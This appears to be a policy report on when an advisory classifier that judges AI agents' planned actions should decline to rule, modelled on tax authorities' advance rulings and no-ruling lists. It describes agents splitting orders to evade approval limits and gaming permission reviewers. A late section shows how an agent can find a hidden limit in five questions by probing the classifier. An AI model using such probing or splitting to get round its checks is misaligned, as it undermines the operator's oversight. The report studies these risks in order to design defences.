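# When an advisory classifier of AI conduct should decline to rule

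## What the classifier does and why it would ever decline to answer

An advisory conduct classifier is a language model that AI agents can consult before they act. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. The agent that consults the classifier, called the requesting agent, describes what it plans to do, and the classifier issues a ruling that the act is permitted or forbidden under a stated set of rules. The operator is the organization that runs the classifier and is responsible for its output.

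Sometimes the classifier gives neither answer, and any such response is a non-ruling, whatever the reason. Someone has to decide when the classifier should give a non-ruling and what the requesting agent may do afterwards. Tax authorities have faced the same two decisions for decades.

### Advance rulings

A company planning a merger may not know how the merger will be taxed. In many countries it can describe the deal to the tax authority beforehand, and the authority will state in writing what tax treatment it will apply. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls this reply a letter ruling and publishes the terms for these rulings each year, currently in Revenue Procedure 2026-1. The taxpayer must provide a complete statement of the facts, the business reasons for the deal and copies of the contracts. The IRS then applies the law to those facts.

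The ruling gives the taxpayer the right to rely on the answer. An IRS examiner who later audits the return checks that the taxpayer described the facts accurately and carried out the deal substantially as proposed, and that the law has not changed. If so, the examiner should apply the ruling. The IRS may revoke a ruling it later considers wrong, but it generally does not do so retroactively against a taxpayer who relied on it in good faith for a deal that was still being planned. A taxpayer who misstated or left out a controlling fact loses that protection. The ruling also covers only one taxpayer and one transaction, so a competitor with an identical merger cannot rely on it.

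A mistaken ruling can therefore cost the authority tax revenue, which is a good reason to be selective about when to rule. The IRS rules only when it considers a ruling appropriate "in the interest of sound tax administration", and it publishes a yearly list of matters on which it ordinarily will not rule.

The same arrangement works for AI agents with few changes. Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies but requires approval for orders above $10,000. The agent asks the classifier whether it may place two $6,000 orders with one supplier a week apart. Each order is below the limit, but together they total $12,000. The request as worded fits two cases. The agent may have had a single need and split it, which most finance departments would call dodging the approval rule. Or the second need may have arisen only after the first order went out, in which case hardly anyone would object.

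### Classification institutions

The case for giving agents somewhere to ask such questions owes much to Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. In a model that Hadfield and Barry Weingast published in 2012, an orderly group needs a classification institution, which publicly labels every kind of behaviour as punishable or not, and a way to deter the punishable kind. For most of history, ordinary members have done the punishing, by criticising offenders or shutting them out. Punishing is a burden on those who do it, and it works poorly if everyone punishes different things. A chief, a council of elders or a court solves that problem by telling everyone which behaviour is punishable.

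Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, tested whether language-model agents can find such an institution and follow it. They start from the game theory result that many different schemes of punishment can sustain cooperation among people who deal with each other repeatedly, so the group has to settle on one. The group can do so by following an institution's announcement. As long as everyone else punishes according to the announcement, no member gains by punishing according to a private view instead. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

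The test took place in an imaginary farming village with five crops, where one or more chieftains announced each round which fruit to harvest. In some runs the scripted villagers all followed one particular chieftain, and in others they ignored the only chieftain. In both cases they criticised anyone who did differently. A newcomer running on GPT-4 then joined the village, with instructions to be a good citizen. Some newcomers also had a "normative module", which made the agent predict whether the villagers would criticise a planned act and whether each chieftain would, and then give more weight to the chieftains whose view matched the villagers'.

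With the module, the newcomer picked the recognised chieftain's crop at least 90% of the time in every setting. Without it, the newcomer often failed to settle on that crop. When five villagers ignored the only chieftain, the newcomer with the module learned to do the same, while the one without it mostly kept obeying. The experiment was small, with three runs per setting and neighbours following a script, but it gives operators a concrete example of how authority depends on other people's behaviour. The chieftain had authority only because the villagers acted on the announcements, and a classifier has authority only if people act on its rulings. If a company's finance staff disregard those rulings, agents have little reason to follow them.

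Hadfield has since argued, in an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, that machines should be able to ask "Would this be okay?", perhaps of a specialised model or a quickly assembled jury. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) lists "real-time classification APIs" (interfaces through which other programs can query a classifier) among the institutions agents will need. Such a service would be part of what *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls agent infrastructure, the shared systems outside the agents that shape how they interact. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the most detailed version and suggests that the service could pass hard questions to a human jury on the spot, or predict what such a jury would decide.

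An advisory classifier predicts how the people who own a rule would apply it. If the company has never decided whether two orders a week apart count as one, the accurate reply is that nobody has settled the matter yet. The 2012 model has only two labels, with no third for unsettled cases. In Hadfield's account, groups invent courts and councils because general rules leave gaps that someone has to fill, so an institution that declines to rule in doubtful cases fails the group exactly where it is needed. That would be a decisive objection to declining if the classifier were the institution, but it only predicts what the institution would decide.

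### What exists in 2026

Several kinds of software already judge what AI agents do. Guard models label text as safe or unsafe, and a few add a third label in between. Permission classifiers, which are closer to this report's subject, judge an agent's actions just before they run.

The best-documented classifier of this kind is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each risky step. In "auto mode" a classifier decides instead, and this has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the model reasons at length before allowing or blocking it.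 The agent receives the reason for any block and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to the user, or shuts down if no user is present.

OpenAI has a counterpart for its coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that only decides whether a particular boundary-crossing action should run, under a published policy. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that this agent can approve low-risk actions, and riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorised, without interrupting anyone. OpenAI stops a run after repeated denials to discourage agents from gaming the reviewer.

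These systems check an action when the agent attempts it, rather than advising the agent beforehand, and a block stops the action. They bring in a human after three blocks in a row, even if the classifier was confident each time, but still issue a verdict on a single action when the classifier is very unsure. Research prototypes can be just as binary. The judge in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) receives a list of norms and an agent's recent actions, and must return 1 for a clear violation or 0 for none.

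As of December 2026, no public advisory conduct classifier appears to have a published policy on declining to rule. An operator who wants such a policy has to assemble it from tax practice and from research on classifiers that can decline to answer.

Anthropic's own error analysis suggests where a third answer might be useful. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether something the user had said earlier amounted to consent for that particular step. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not obviously agreed to have its history overwritten. The purchasing agent's case is similar. Its company has plainly authorised purchases under $10,000, but it is unclear whether that authorisation covers a pair of them.

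### Five responses that are easy to confuse

When the purchasing agent does not hear "permitted", it may have received any of five quite different replies.

| Response | Ground for it | Reply to the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling of "forbidden" | The rules prohibit the act on the stated facts | The two orders count as one order of $12,000, so the agent may not place them without approval |
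| No-ruling area | The operator announced in advance that it will not rule on this class of question | The classifier never rules on whether separate orders count as one |
| Abstention | The classifier is too unsure in this case | The facts are complete, but the wording of the rule does not settle whether a week's gap makes two orders |
| Request for more facts | A missing fact could decide the matter | Did the agent already expect the second order when it planned the first? |
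| Escalation | A human can decide the request | The request has gone to the finance manager, who will reply |

Only a ruling of "forbidden" tells the agent anything about what the rules require. Designers will be tempted to treat the other rulings as "forbidden" too, because a system that can only allow or block has to turn doubt into one or the other. When many blocks mean only "unclear", agents gradually lose the ability to tell a firm prohibition from a case the classifier was unsure about, and they drop a good deal of legitimate work.

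A no-ruling area and an abstention both leave the question open, but the agent should learn different things from them. A no-ruling area depends only on the topic, so the agent can look it up before asking, and rewording the request will not help. An abstention concerns one case, and a slightly different case might well get a ruling. The IRS has a list of topics on which it will not rule, and it also reserves the right to decline a particular request because of its facts. On questions that still await a regulation, it may rule when the answer is reasonably certain but not free from doubt. Occasionally it may rule even when the answer is not reasonably certain, if doing so serves tax administration.

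When the classifier asks for more facts, it waits for the agent to respond. The IRS gives taxpayers 21 days after a conference to submit new material in writing, then rules on what it has or declines to rule. But the classifier's question can reveal which fact matters, and a purchasing agent determined to get its orders through would then know what to claim about its plans.

An escalated case will still get an answer, but from someone else. Tax practice also restricts escalation. A taxpayer has no right to appeal a branch's decision to a higher official, and the IRS generally offers meetings at that level only when a case raises significant issues of policy or administration and a further meeting would help.

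### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a classifier that sometimes declines is doing. Coverage is the share of requests that receive a ruling. Selective risk is the error rate among those rulings:

coverage = rulings ÷ requests

selective risk = wrong rulings ÷ rulings

Suppose a classifier rules on all 1,000 requests it receives and gets 60 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 6%. If it instead abstains on the 200 requests where it is least sure, and 44 of the 60 errors were among them, it makes 800 rulings, of which 16 are wrong. Coverage drops to 80% and selective risk to 2%, but the classifier no longer answers 156 requests that it would have got right. An escalated request counts as uncovered even if a human answers it an hour later, because only the classifier's own answers count as rulings.

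The gain depends entirely on the classifier being unsure about the requests it is more likely to get wrong. If it had picked the 200 requests at random, it would have avoided about 12 errors and made 48 in the remaining 800, leaving its error rate at 6%.

Selective risk also counts wrongly blocked actions and wrongly permitted ones together, though their consequences are very different. Anthropic reports them separately. Its full auto mode pipeline blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, which the company counts as false alarms, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The second figure is rough because the sample is small. If 50 actions in 10,000 are dangerous and both rates hold, the classifier wrongly blocks about 40 harmless actions and permits eight or nine dangerous ones. Its overall error rate is then only about 0.5%, even though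 it permits roughly one in six dangerous actions. An operator who publishes a single selective risk should also publish the rate of wrong "permitted" rulings.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

If the classifier wrongly tells the purchasing agent that it may place both orders, the agent will place them. It may well treat the next large purchase the same way, and so may any other agent that asks the same question. Letter rulings limit this kind of damage because each one binds the tax authority only for one taxpayer and one transaction. A classifier can repeat its mistake to thousands of agents in an afternoon. The company can hardly blame an agent for following the answer it was given.

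Declining avoids all this, but the agent still has to do something about the supplies, so it falls back on its own reading of the rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well agents infer unstated rules. It put language-model agents into simulated cafés and shops where everyone was subject to a hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the rule from what others did and from the public marks that violators received. It then had to finish an errand without violating the rule, which the strongest of seven models managed 55.3% of the time. The models learned somewhat from sanctions for their own violations, and very little from watching other agents.

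The rules in that experiment were deliberately arbitrary so that no model could know them from training. Spending limits are more familiar, so an agent would probably guess better about split orders than about doors. The way the models learned is more worrying for an operator, because an agent that has to break a rule to discover it could lose a company's money while guessing.

Sending every doubtful request to a person is less safe than it looks. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and swapped one approval prompt in each for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not guarding their own code, so the gap may be narrower in real work. Those limitations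 don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and the decline means that each unnecessary escalation is likely to make the person's answer to the next one a little worse.

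## Publishing a list of matters that will not be ruled on

Some questions are poorly suited to a ruling no matter who asks them. An operator who can identify these questions can list them in advance, so that agents don't submit them and reviewers don't have to read them. Tax authorities have published such lists for decades. The American list is worth studying because the IRS sorts its entries by how firmly it refuses to rule and by what the taxpayer can do instead.

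### The American list

The current list, Revenue Procedure 2026-3, has four tiers. A revenue procedure is a published statement of how the IRS conducts some part of its business.

| Tier | Numbered entries | What the taxpayer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 154 | Look for certainty elsewhere | Whether a house is the taxpayer's principal residence |
| Not ordinarily | 68 | Show "unique and compelling reasons" for a ruling | How many years an asset will remain useful |
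| Under study | 15 | Wait until the IRS publishes an answer | Whether a company is active enough for its investors to get a tax break on small-business stock |
| Automatic approval | 9 | Follow a standard procedure | Changing the annual accounting period |

The totals overstate the list a little, since 24 of the 154 "never" entries only point to another entry. But the "never" and "not ordinarily" tiers also each have a dozen or so general areas, such as any question about proposed legislation. The list is also growing. *Questions the IRS Will Not Answer* (Cauble 2022) counts 141 specific topics under "never" and 63 under "not ordinarily" in 2021.

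A taxpayer who hopes to qualify for an exception under "not ordinarily" can ask for a meeting before applying. Under "automatic approval", a business that meets published conditions can change its accounting period without an individual ruling. If it doesn't meet them, it ordinarily can't get a ruling instead.

"Under study" is supposed to be a temporary status, but the IRS sets no deadline for a decision. One entry covers questions that the IRS described as under study in 2006.

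### Reasons for excluding a question

The IRS seldom explains an individual entry, as Cauble points out, so sorting the entries by reason relies partly on their wording. The largest group concerns facts that are hard to judge from an application. The IRS will not rule on whether an employee's pay is reasonable in amount or whether a payment is a gift. It ordinarily declines any question that is "primarily one of fact", such as the market value of a property. A purchasing classifier would have the same trouble judging a supplier's price, because the request would not show what other suppliers charge.

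Questions of purpose are harder still. The IRS will not rule on whether someone acquired a company to avoid tax, or whether shareholders signed a contract mainly to get around a limit on classes of stock. It calls the contract question "inherently factual in nature". Cauble says it seems odd to ask the IRS about one's own motive, and suggests that the taxpayer really wants to know what motive the IRS would infer from the visible evidence. The purchasing agent with two $6,000 orders is asking much the same question.

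Other entries appear to reflect unsettled law. The IRS will not rule on whether someone who lends digital assets and is owed identical ones in return has a taxable gain or loss. This year it added to the list arrangements that let employees draw earned wages before payday. Both entries are in the "never" tier, so taxpayers have no promise of an answer. A company that intends to settle a question should label it "under study" and give a date.

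Litigation is another reason to decline to rule. After a court decides an issue against the government, the IRS will not rule on that issue until the government has decided whether to accept the decision or keep litigating. It also ordinarily declines to rule on a deal if the parties are suing each other over any part of it. A company might likewise exclude purchases from a supplier it is in a legal dispute with, since the supplier could quote the ruling.

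The IRS also refuses to say whether a planned transaction would expose the taxpayer to a criminal penalty, or whether a penalty applies to a tax preparer who discloses client information, probably because prosecutors and courts make the final decision on such matters. Operators that copy this exclusion should limit it to the legal question, so that a classifier can decline to say whether an act is a crime and still rule that the company forbids it. If the exclusion also covered the act itself, agents would get no answer in some of the cases where a firm "forbidden" matters most.

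Sometimes the decision belongs to another body. The IRS, for example, will not determine the employment status of certain state and local government workers without a written decision from the Social Security Administration about the position. Similarly, a purchasing classifier could leave the security approval of new software to the IT department.

Lack of staff is the IRS's reason that applies least well to a classifier. By Cauble's figures, the IRS had the equivalent of 92,577 full-time employees in 2009 and 73,519 in 2018. But it was already refusing factual questions in 1960, so the shortage can't explain the whole policy. Producing a ruling with a classifier takes very little effort, and the scarce resource is the time of the people who own the rules.

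For a similar reason, operators should not copy the IRS's reluctance to give "comfort rulings", which confirm what published law already makes clear. Easy questions take a classifier little work, and it is likely to get them right. The IRS itself relaxed this policy in 2024, when it took issues under four tax provisions on corporate restructuring off its "not ordinarily" list and allowed comfort rulings on them (IRS, *Rev. Proc. 2026-21*, 2026).

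### Refusals that never reach the list

The list is incomplete by design, because the IRS may decline requests on other issues. When it declines one for lack of resources, it promises "a consistent approach" to everyone who asks for a ruling on the same issue. It also promises to consider adding the issue to the list at the first opportunity.

The IRS does not report individual refusals unless they form part of a significant pattern, so a taxpayer may spend weeks preparing a request that the IRS turned down for somebody else the month before. Outsiders also can't check whether the IRS is keeping its promise of consistency until a new entry appears on the list. A classifier's operator can easily do better by publishing monthly counts of refusals by topic and reason. Its logs already contain every refusal, and it can publish the counts without identifying who asked.

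### South Africa, Britain and Canada

In South Africa, the legislature and the tax authority both set grounds on which the authority may refuse to rule. The statute, reproduced in Acts Online's *Rejection of application for advance ruling*, lets the authority reject questions about market value, questions of a factual nature and anything "unduly time-consuming or resource intensive". It also lets the head of the authority add grounds by public notice. The current notice, the South African Revenue Service's *Additional Considerations in Terms of Section 80(2) of the Tax Administration Act* (2024), adds twenty, including where a company has its place of effective management and whether a seller is acting as an agent or on its own account. Each new notice replaces all earlier ones, so an applicant needs to read only the statute and the current notice.

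Britain's list is much shorter. According to *Find out about the Non-Statutory Clearance Service*, HMRC, the British tax authority, gives no clearances on matters of fact, such as whether certain activities amount to a business, or on its venture capital schemes. Applicants learn more from an HMRC refusal than from the American list, because HMRC's staff manual page *Clearance arrangements* requires officers to explain a refusal "in full", as soon as possible, and to direct the customer to the relevant law or guidance.

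Canada is more flexible about questions of fact. Under the Canada Revenue Agency's *Advance Income Tax Rulings and Technical Interpretations* (2022), the agency generally will not rule if it would have to infer facts or intentions from the circumstances. It will consider ruling if the applicant supplies a complete and detailed account with supporting evidence. It has sometimes ruled on such questions, including whether one property counts as a replacement for another.

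The Canadian list is harder to use, though, because it also excludes from rulings whatever the agency has "publicly announced" elsewhere. *Tax Shelters* (Moore, 2017) describes one such exclusion, for certain partnership financing arrangements, which the agency announced when answering a question at a tax conference. An agent can't be expected to search old conference answers, so a classifier's exclusions should all be in one file.

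### What a refusal gives away

Suppose the classifier had no list and declined requests one at a time. It receives 100 requests about pairs of orders like the purchasing agent's, and on a full review the finance department would allow 70 and forbid 30. If the classifier declines only when the answer would have been "forbidden", then every non-ruling is a "no" in disguise. A milder bias has a similar effect. If the classifier declines 20 of the 30 forbidden requests and five of the 70 permitted ones, an agent can work out what a non-ruling means:

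chance that a declined act is forbidden = forbidden acts declined ÷ all acts declined = 20 ÷ 25 = 80%

If a published entry excludes all 100 requests, the chance is 30%, exactly what it was before the agent asked.

Agents that notice the leak will treat every non-ruling as a prohibition, so they will drop the five permitted purchases along with the rest. The operator has then in effect forbidden something without having to defend the decision.

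American tax practice has a leak of this kind, because a withdrawn request for a ruling hints that the answer was unfavourable. When the IRS is about to rule against a taxpayer, it tells the taxpayer and offers a chance to withdraw the request, Cauble explains. The hint is weak, since taxpayers also abandon deals for reasons unrelated to tax. Some taxpayers do see an adverse ruling through. TaxProf Blog's *Winning by Losing* (2024) describes research that found 461 adverse rulings, although people had assumed there were hardly any because taxpayers know the answer well in advance and can withdraw for any reason. Outsiders seldom learn of a withdrawal, whereas an agent that asks the classifier for a ruling always knows when it hasn't received one.

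The wording of a refusal can also reveal the answer. In 1985 the IRS considered small weekly payments that a charity made to disabled people in a training programme. It wrote that the payments appeared to be possible gifts, but declined to rule because this was a question of fact. That wording gave the charity a fairly good idea of what the IRS thought. A classifier should therefore use the same refusal text for every request that falls under a given entry on the list.

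Exceptions also cause trouble. The IRS ordinarily will not say whether an investment in a company is stock or debt, but it may make an exception if the taxpayer believes the facts strongly support "stock" and has compelling reasons for asking. A taxpayer who is refused that exception may reasonably suspect that the case for "stock" was weak.

South Africa recently removed discretion of this kind from its list for advance pricing agreements, which settle in advance how related companies in different countries will price their dealings with each other. The South African Revenue Service's *Draft notice under section 76I(b)* (2026), from April, set out circumstances in which the authority "may reject" an application. The final version from August, *Rejection of an application for a DTA APA* (2026), changed this to "will reject". A refusal now shows only that the application met a listed condition,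 whereas under the draft wording it could also have reflected what officials thought of the case.

### What a list gives away

Publishing the list has a drawback, because it shows agents which matters the classifier will not rule on. A purchasing agent under pressure to work quickly might start splitting every $12,000 purchase into two orders, knowing that the classifier will never call the pair forbidden. Keeping the list secret would not prevent this for long, because agents would learn what is on it by asking the classifier, and agents that share a memory would all know once one of them had asked.

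It is more useful to name a person to decide such cases in the meantime and count the purchases in the excluded area before and after publication. A sudden rise in pairs of orders just under $10,000 would be good evidence that agents are exploiting the entry.

A list can also be too broad, which is Cauble's main complaint about the American one. The IRS tends to exclude questions that depend heavily on individual facts, but individual rulings help most with these questions because general guidance helps least. Before the IRS added gifts to the list in 2008, it ruled that a church's payment to its retiring pastor could be a gift, and that a house left to a friend who had moved in to care for the owner was pay.

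Cauble examines eight possible reasons for the policy, including slow fact-finding, invented facts, the risk of showing people how to avoid tax, and rulings that look inconsistent. She thinks some of these reasons justify refusing particular requests, but none justifies excluding a whole topic.

The IRS never has to answer most of the questions it refuses to rule on, because by her own figures it audited only 0.5% of returns in 2018. This weakens her argument that refusing may not save any work, since the IRS will face the same question if it audits the taxpayer. She argues more persuasively that cautious taxpayers may pay more than they owe while aggressive ones take advantage of the uncertainty. A broad list would probably divide agents in the same way, with careful ones giving up legitimate purchases and bold ones going ahead.

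The case for a published list is therefore strongest when its entries are narrow. An operator will still have to decline some unlisted requests, as all of these tax authorities do, but it should treat several similar refusals as a reason to add an entry.

### A procedure for the classifier

Whoever owns a rule should decide which questions about it go on the list. The finance department owns the $10,000 limit, so the finance director signs the entry. The IRS divides the work similarly, with a separate list for international matters in its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026). The engineers who run the classifier can propose entries from its logs but should not be able to add them, because they could use exclusions to hide questions that the classifier gets wrong.

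The evidence for excluding a matter should fit the reason given. If the reason is that a rule is unsettled, the operator can have two finance managers separately decide the same past requests. If they nearly always agree, the rule is settled and the classifier should learn it. If the reason is a missing fact, the operator should show that requests regularly lack the deciding fact and that asking for it does not help. If the reason is a dispute with a supplier, a reference to the case is enough.

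Every entry also needs an expiry date. The 2026 edition of the IRS list added eleven entries to the "never" and "not ordinarily" tiers and removed three from "under study". The IRS can also change the list between editions, and Western CPE, which trains tax professionals, reports a modification that took effect in May. But annual publication does not force anyone to reconsider an old entry, as the questions left over from 2006 show. A classifier's entry that nobody renews by its date should lapse, and the classifier should go back to handling those requests one by one.

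Matching a request to the list should depend on the question the classifier would have to decide, rather than on the request's wording. It should also happen before the classifier works out an answer, so that the answer can't influence the match. Matching this early won't always be possible. The South African Revenue Service may reject an application partway through review if an exclusion turns out to apply, according to its *Advance Tax Rulings System* (2021).

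An operator can check late matches by having the classifier rule privately on a sample of them and a sample of early ones. If it rules 80% of the late matches "forbidden" but only 30% of the early ones, it is probably using the entry to avoid "forbidden" rulings.

An agent that looks up an entry may still be unsure whether it applies. The South African Revenue Service's *No Rulings List* (2012) let applicants who were unsure whether the exclusion for tax avoidance applied submit a draft before paying the fee. A free check of a draft request would serve the same purpose for an agent.

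Now suppose that two finance managers separately judge 40 past requests about paired orders. They agree on 31. All nine disagreements concern agents that thought, when placing the first order, that they might need a second but weren't sure. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Do two orders to one supplier count as one if the agent thought it might need the second when it placed the first? |
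| Tier | Under study |
| Reason | The finance department has not decided |
| Evidence | Two managers disagreed on nine of 40 past requests, all of this kind |
| Still open to a ruling | Pairs that the agent planned from the start, pairs where it did not foresee the second order, and pairs totalling $10,000 or less |
| Added by | Finance director, 1 December 2026 |
| Who decides meanwhile | Purchasing manager |
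| Expires | 1 March 2027 |

The "still open" line is modeled on an IRS practice. The IRS will not rule on whether certain sales of stock have tax avoidance as a principal purpose, unless the facts are materially identical to those in one of six published rulings. The line lets the classifier still rule on most requests. If the agent needed $12,000 of supplies all along and split the order, the classifier rules "forbidden", but if the second need came as a surprise, it rules "permitted". Two $4,000 orders are also permitted, because their total is under the limit. Only the agent that half expected the second order gets a non-ruling, which includes the reason, the purchasing manager's name and the expiry date.

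By March the finance department might decide that any two orders to the same supplier within 30 days count as one. Agents could then apply the rule by checking the dates and adding the amounts, and the entry could come off the list. The new rule would also apply when an agent had not foreseen the second order, a case the classifier used to permit. The company would have to decide whether a rule that agents can apply without asking anyone is worth some extra approvals.

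## Turning away hypothetical, abusive and boundary-probing requests

Besides excluding whole classes of question in a published list, tax authorities refuse individual requests on topics where they would normally rule. The applicant may have no real deal in mind, may be repeating an argument that courts have rejected, or may want official approval for a way around the tax. A classifier could refuse on similar grounds when agents use it to hunt for loopholes, but several of these refusals work badly when an agent gets its answer in seconds rather than the weeks a taxpayer may wait.

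### Frivolous requests and requests for comfort

The IRS will not rule on a frivolous issue, which it defines as one "without basis in fact or law" or one that courts have already held groundless. Its published examples include the claims that wages are not income and that tax applies only to coins minted under a gold or silver standard. A purchasing agent might similarly argue that the $10,000 limit binds human staff but not software.

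The IRS can safely ignore such arguments because it has already published its answer to them. An agent that received a non-ruling might conclude the question was open, so the classifier should rule "forbidden" and give the same short explanation every time.

Authorities are also reluctant to confirm what is already clear. HMRC requires applicants to show genuine uncertainty and turns away anyone who only wants reassurance. The IRS has a similar policy, but may give a comfort ruling if it is ruling on another issue in the same transaction, presumably because its staff have already read the file. A classifier, however, should answer easy questions, for the reasons given earlier.

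### Requests made to avoid a rule

The IRS will not rule on whether a deal has economic substance, which means roughly whether the deal changes anything for the taxpayer besides the tax bill. It also will not rule on the results of a deal that has no genuine business purpose or whose main purpose is to reduce federal tax.

In Britain, HMRC will not clear transactions it regards as tax avoidance or approve tax planning products. A newer service for investments of £300 million or more, described in HMRC's *Advance Tax Certainty Service*, also excludes any legal test that depends on the taxpayer's main purpose or motive. The one concession is that, for certain rules on loans and derivatives, HMRC may tell the company that the risk of a later challenge to its purpose is low.

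The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, gives more detailed grounds. Its *Handboek Vooroverleg 2025* (2025) allows an inspector to refuse a request if saving tax is the decisive motive, if the act has little practical meaning apart from the tax advantage, or if the answer would defeat the purpose of the law. One example is a person who forms a partnership with their own company, mainly to claim a deduction for the self-employed, and can't give another business reason. In another, from the official collection *Voorbeelden wel/geen toegang tot ruling met internationaal karakter*, a company takes a large interest-free loan from a related company abroad, then wants to deduct interest it never pays.

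The authority can refuse a request on any one of the Dutch grounds, but to defeat an arrangement in court as an abuse of law, it has to satisfy every one of a similar set of conditions. Some of the people it turns away are therefore within the law, and they cannot tell from the refusal whether they are.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) may decline to give a private ruling if the request is frivolous or vexatious, or if the applicant is not seriously contemplating the arrangement. Its guidance, *When we would not give a private ruling* (2025), does not list tax avoidance as a ground for refusal. Applicants can demand written reasons and the evidence behind them, and may be able to ask a federal court to review the refusal.

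The Belastingdienst defends its policy by arguing that it is fair for people who explore the limits of the law to wait for certainty until their tax assessment arrives or the deadline for reassessing them has passed. That argument depends on the authority being able to review the deal later. But in a company, the supplies may have arrived and been paid for before anyone reviews the order.

A classifier has less reason to refuse these requests. Suppose the purchasing agent writes that it wants to avoid the approval step and asks whether placing two orders a week apart would do it. If the company forbids splitting a single need, the classifier should tell the agent that this is "forbidden". If the company limits only the size of each order, the right ruling is "permitted", and the finance department learns that its rule doesn't cover splitting. A refusal would hide either answer. The operator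 can send the finance department a copy of the request and still let the agent have the ruling.

Refusing requests because of a bad motive can also shut out people who are trying to put things right. The Belastingdienst's *Wijziging van het Besluit vooroverleg rulings met een internationaal karakter* (2023) added exceptions to the rule excluding tax-driven deals in international cases, and the Dutch government has promised certainty to companies that completely dismantle an avoidance structure. For the same reason, an agent that has already split an order and asks how to correct it deserves an answer.

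Under *Zekerheid vooraf; Rulings met een internationaal karakter* (2019), the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, publishes anonymous summaries of international requests that ended without a ruling and explains why, so other applicants can see how it applies its grounds. This practice is worth copying as it stands.

### Why authorities refuse hypotheticals

The IRS will not rule on "alternative plans of proposed transactions or on hypothetical situations". It gives no reason, but the rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggest several. The FTC enforces American competition law and gives businesses advisory opinions on planned conduct. Its regulation *Advisory Opinions* rules out hypothetical questions. According to its *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition’s Health Care Division*, the applicant must intend to go ahead, and the plan must be "an actual proposal, not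 a mere possibility".

Saving time and effort is an obvious reason for agencies to turn away hypothetical requests. An FTC opinion typically takes at least several months, and staff who spent that time on hypothetical plans would have less of it for real ones. The IRS estimates that its procedure takes an applicant 80 hours on average. As noted earlier, saving time and effort is a poor reason for a classifier to refuse.

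Missing facts are a better reason to decline a hypothetical request. The FTC's staff do not routinely verify what applicants tell them, and they decline when an informed opinion would require extensive investigation. A plan that exists only as an idea gives them few facts to assess. Even a real plan can have this problem. Sladen's *Court rules on private rulings involving assumptions about future events* (2017), a note by an Australian law firm, describes a taxpayer who asked whether the general anti-avoidance rule would apply to a proposed transaction. The tax commissioner declined to rule because the answer depended on assumptions about the future. The taxpayer won before a single judge, but the Full Federal Court upheld the refusal.

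An agent's hypothetical is often simpler than this. An agent might ask, "Would two $6,000 orders to one supplier, ten days apart and for unrelated needs, require approval?" That question gives the classifier everything it needs to rule. The risk is that the agent later relies on the answer for orders that meet related needs.

A ruling on a hypothetical could also bind the authority before anyone knows the facts of the actual deal. But an authority can discuss a plan without binding itself. IRS staff, for example, may discuss a proposed deal with a taxpayer before the formal request, and nothing they say commits the IRS. A classifier's operator can likewise mark an answer as for planning only and require a new request with the actual facts before the agent acts.

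The remaining reason to turn away hypotheticals is that someone can use a series of them to find exactly where permission ends. This probing is slow at a tax authority but takes almost no time with a classifier.

### Finding a hidden limit in five questions

Suppose the finance department decides that two orders count as separate if enough days pass between them. It picks a minimum gap of between 1 and 30 days, gives the number to the classifier and doesn't tell the agents. The number is 11. An agent can find it by asking each time about a gap near the middle of the range that is still possible:

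| Gap the agent asks about | Ruling | Minimum gaps still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Permitted | 1 to 15 days |
| 8 days | Forbidden | 9 to 15 days |
| 12 days | Permitted | 9 to 12 days |
| 10 days | Forbidden | 11 or 12 days |
| 11 days | Permitted | 11 days |

Each answer removes about half of the possibilities. With *k* yes-or-no answers an agent can tell apart at most 2^*k* values, so the number of questions it needs is the smallest *k* for which

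2^*k* ≥ number of possible limits

Five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 30 values because 2^5 is 32. Identifying a secret spending limit that could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10,000 would take only 14.

These questions are membership queries, a term from learning theory, the mathematical study of how learners work out unknown rules from examples. The learner picks an example and asks whether it belongs to an unknown set, here the set of permitted gaps. The computer scientist Dana Angluin made such queries a standard part of the theory in the 1980s.

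The search is fast because the agent chooses its examples. If it could only watch rulings on other agents' orders, with gaps spread uniformly at random from 1 to 30 days, it would need 45 rulings on average to be certain of the limit, because it would have to see a ruling on a 10-day gap and another on an 11-day gap.

A non-ruling can reveal more about the limit than a ruling would. Suppose the classifier declines to rule on gaps within two days of the limit because it is unsure about them. An agent that knows this asks about 12 days and gets a non-ruling. The limit must then be between 10 and 14 days, which leaves five possibilities, whereas a ruling would have left at least nine. The agent can find the exact number with at most three more questions by looking for the point where non-rulings turn into permissions.

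If the classifier instead declined one question in five at random, the agent would need a little over six questions on average. To keep a non-ruling from revealing anything about the limit, the classifier must decide whether to decline without regard to what the limit is, for example by declining every question about exact gaps.

### When finding the limit does harm

If the company really wants 11 days between orders, an agent that finds the number and waits 11 days is obeying the rule, and the company should publish the number.

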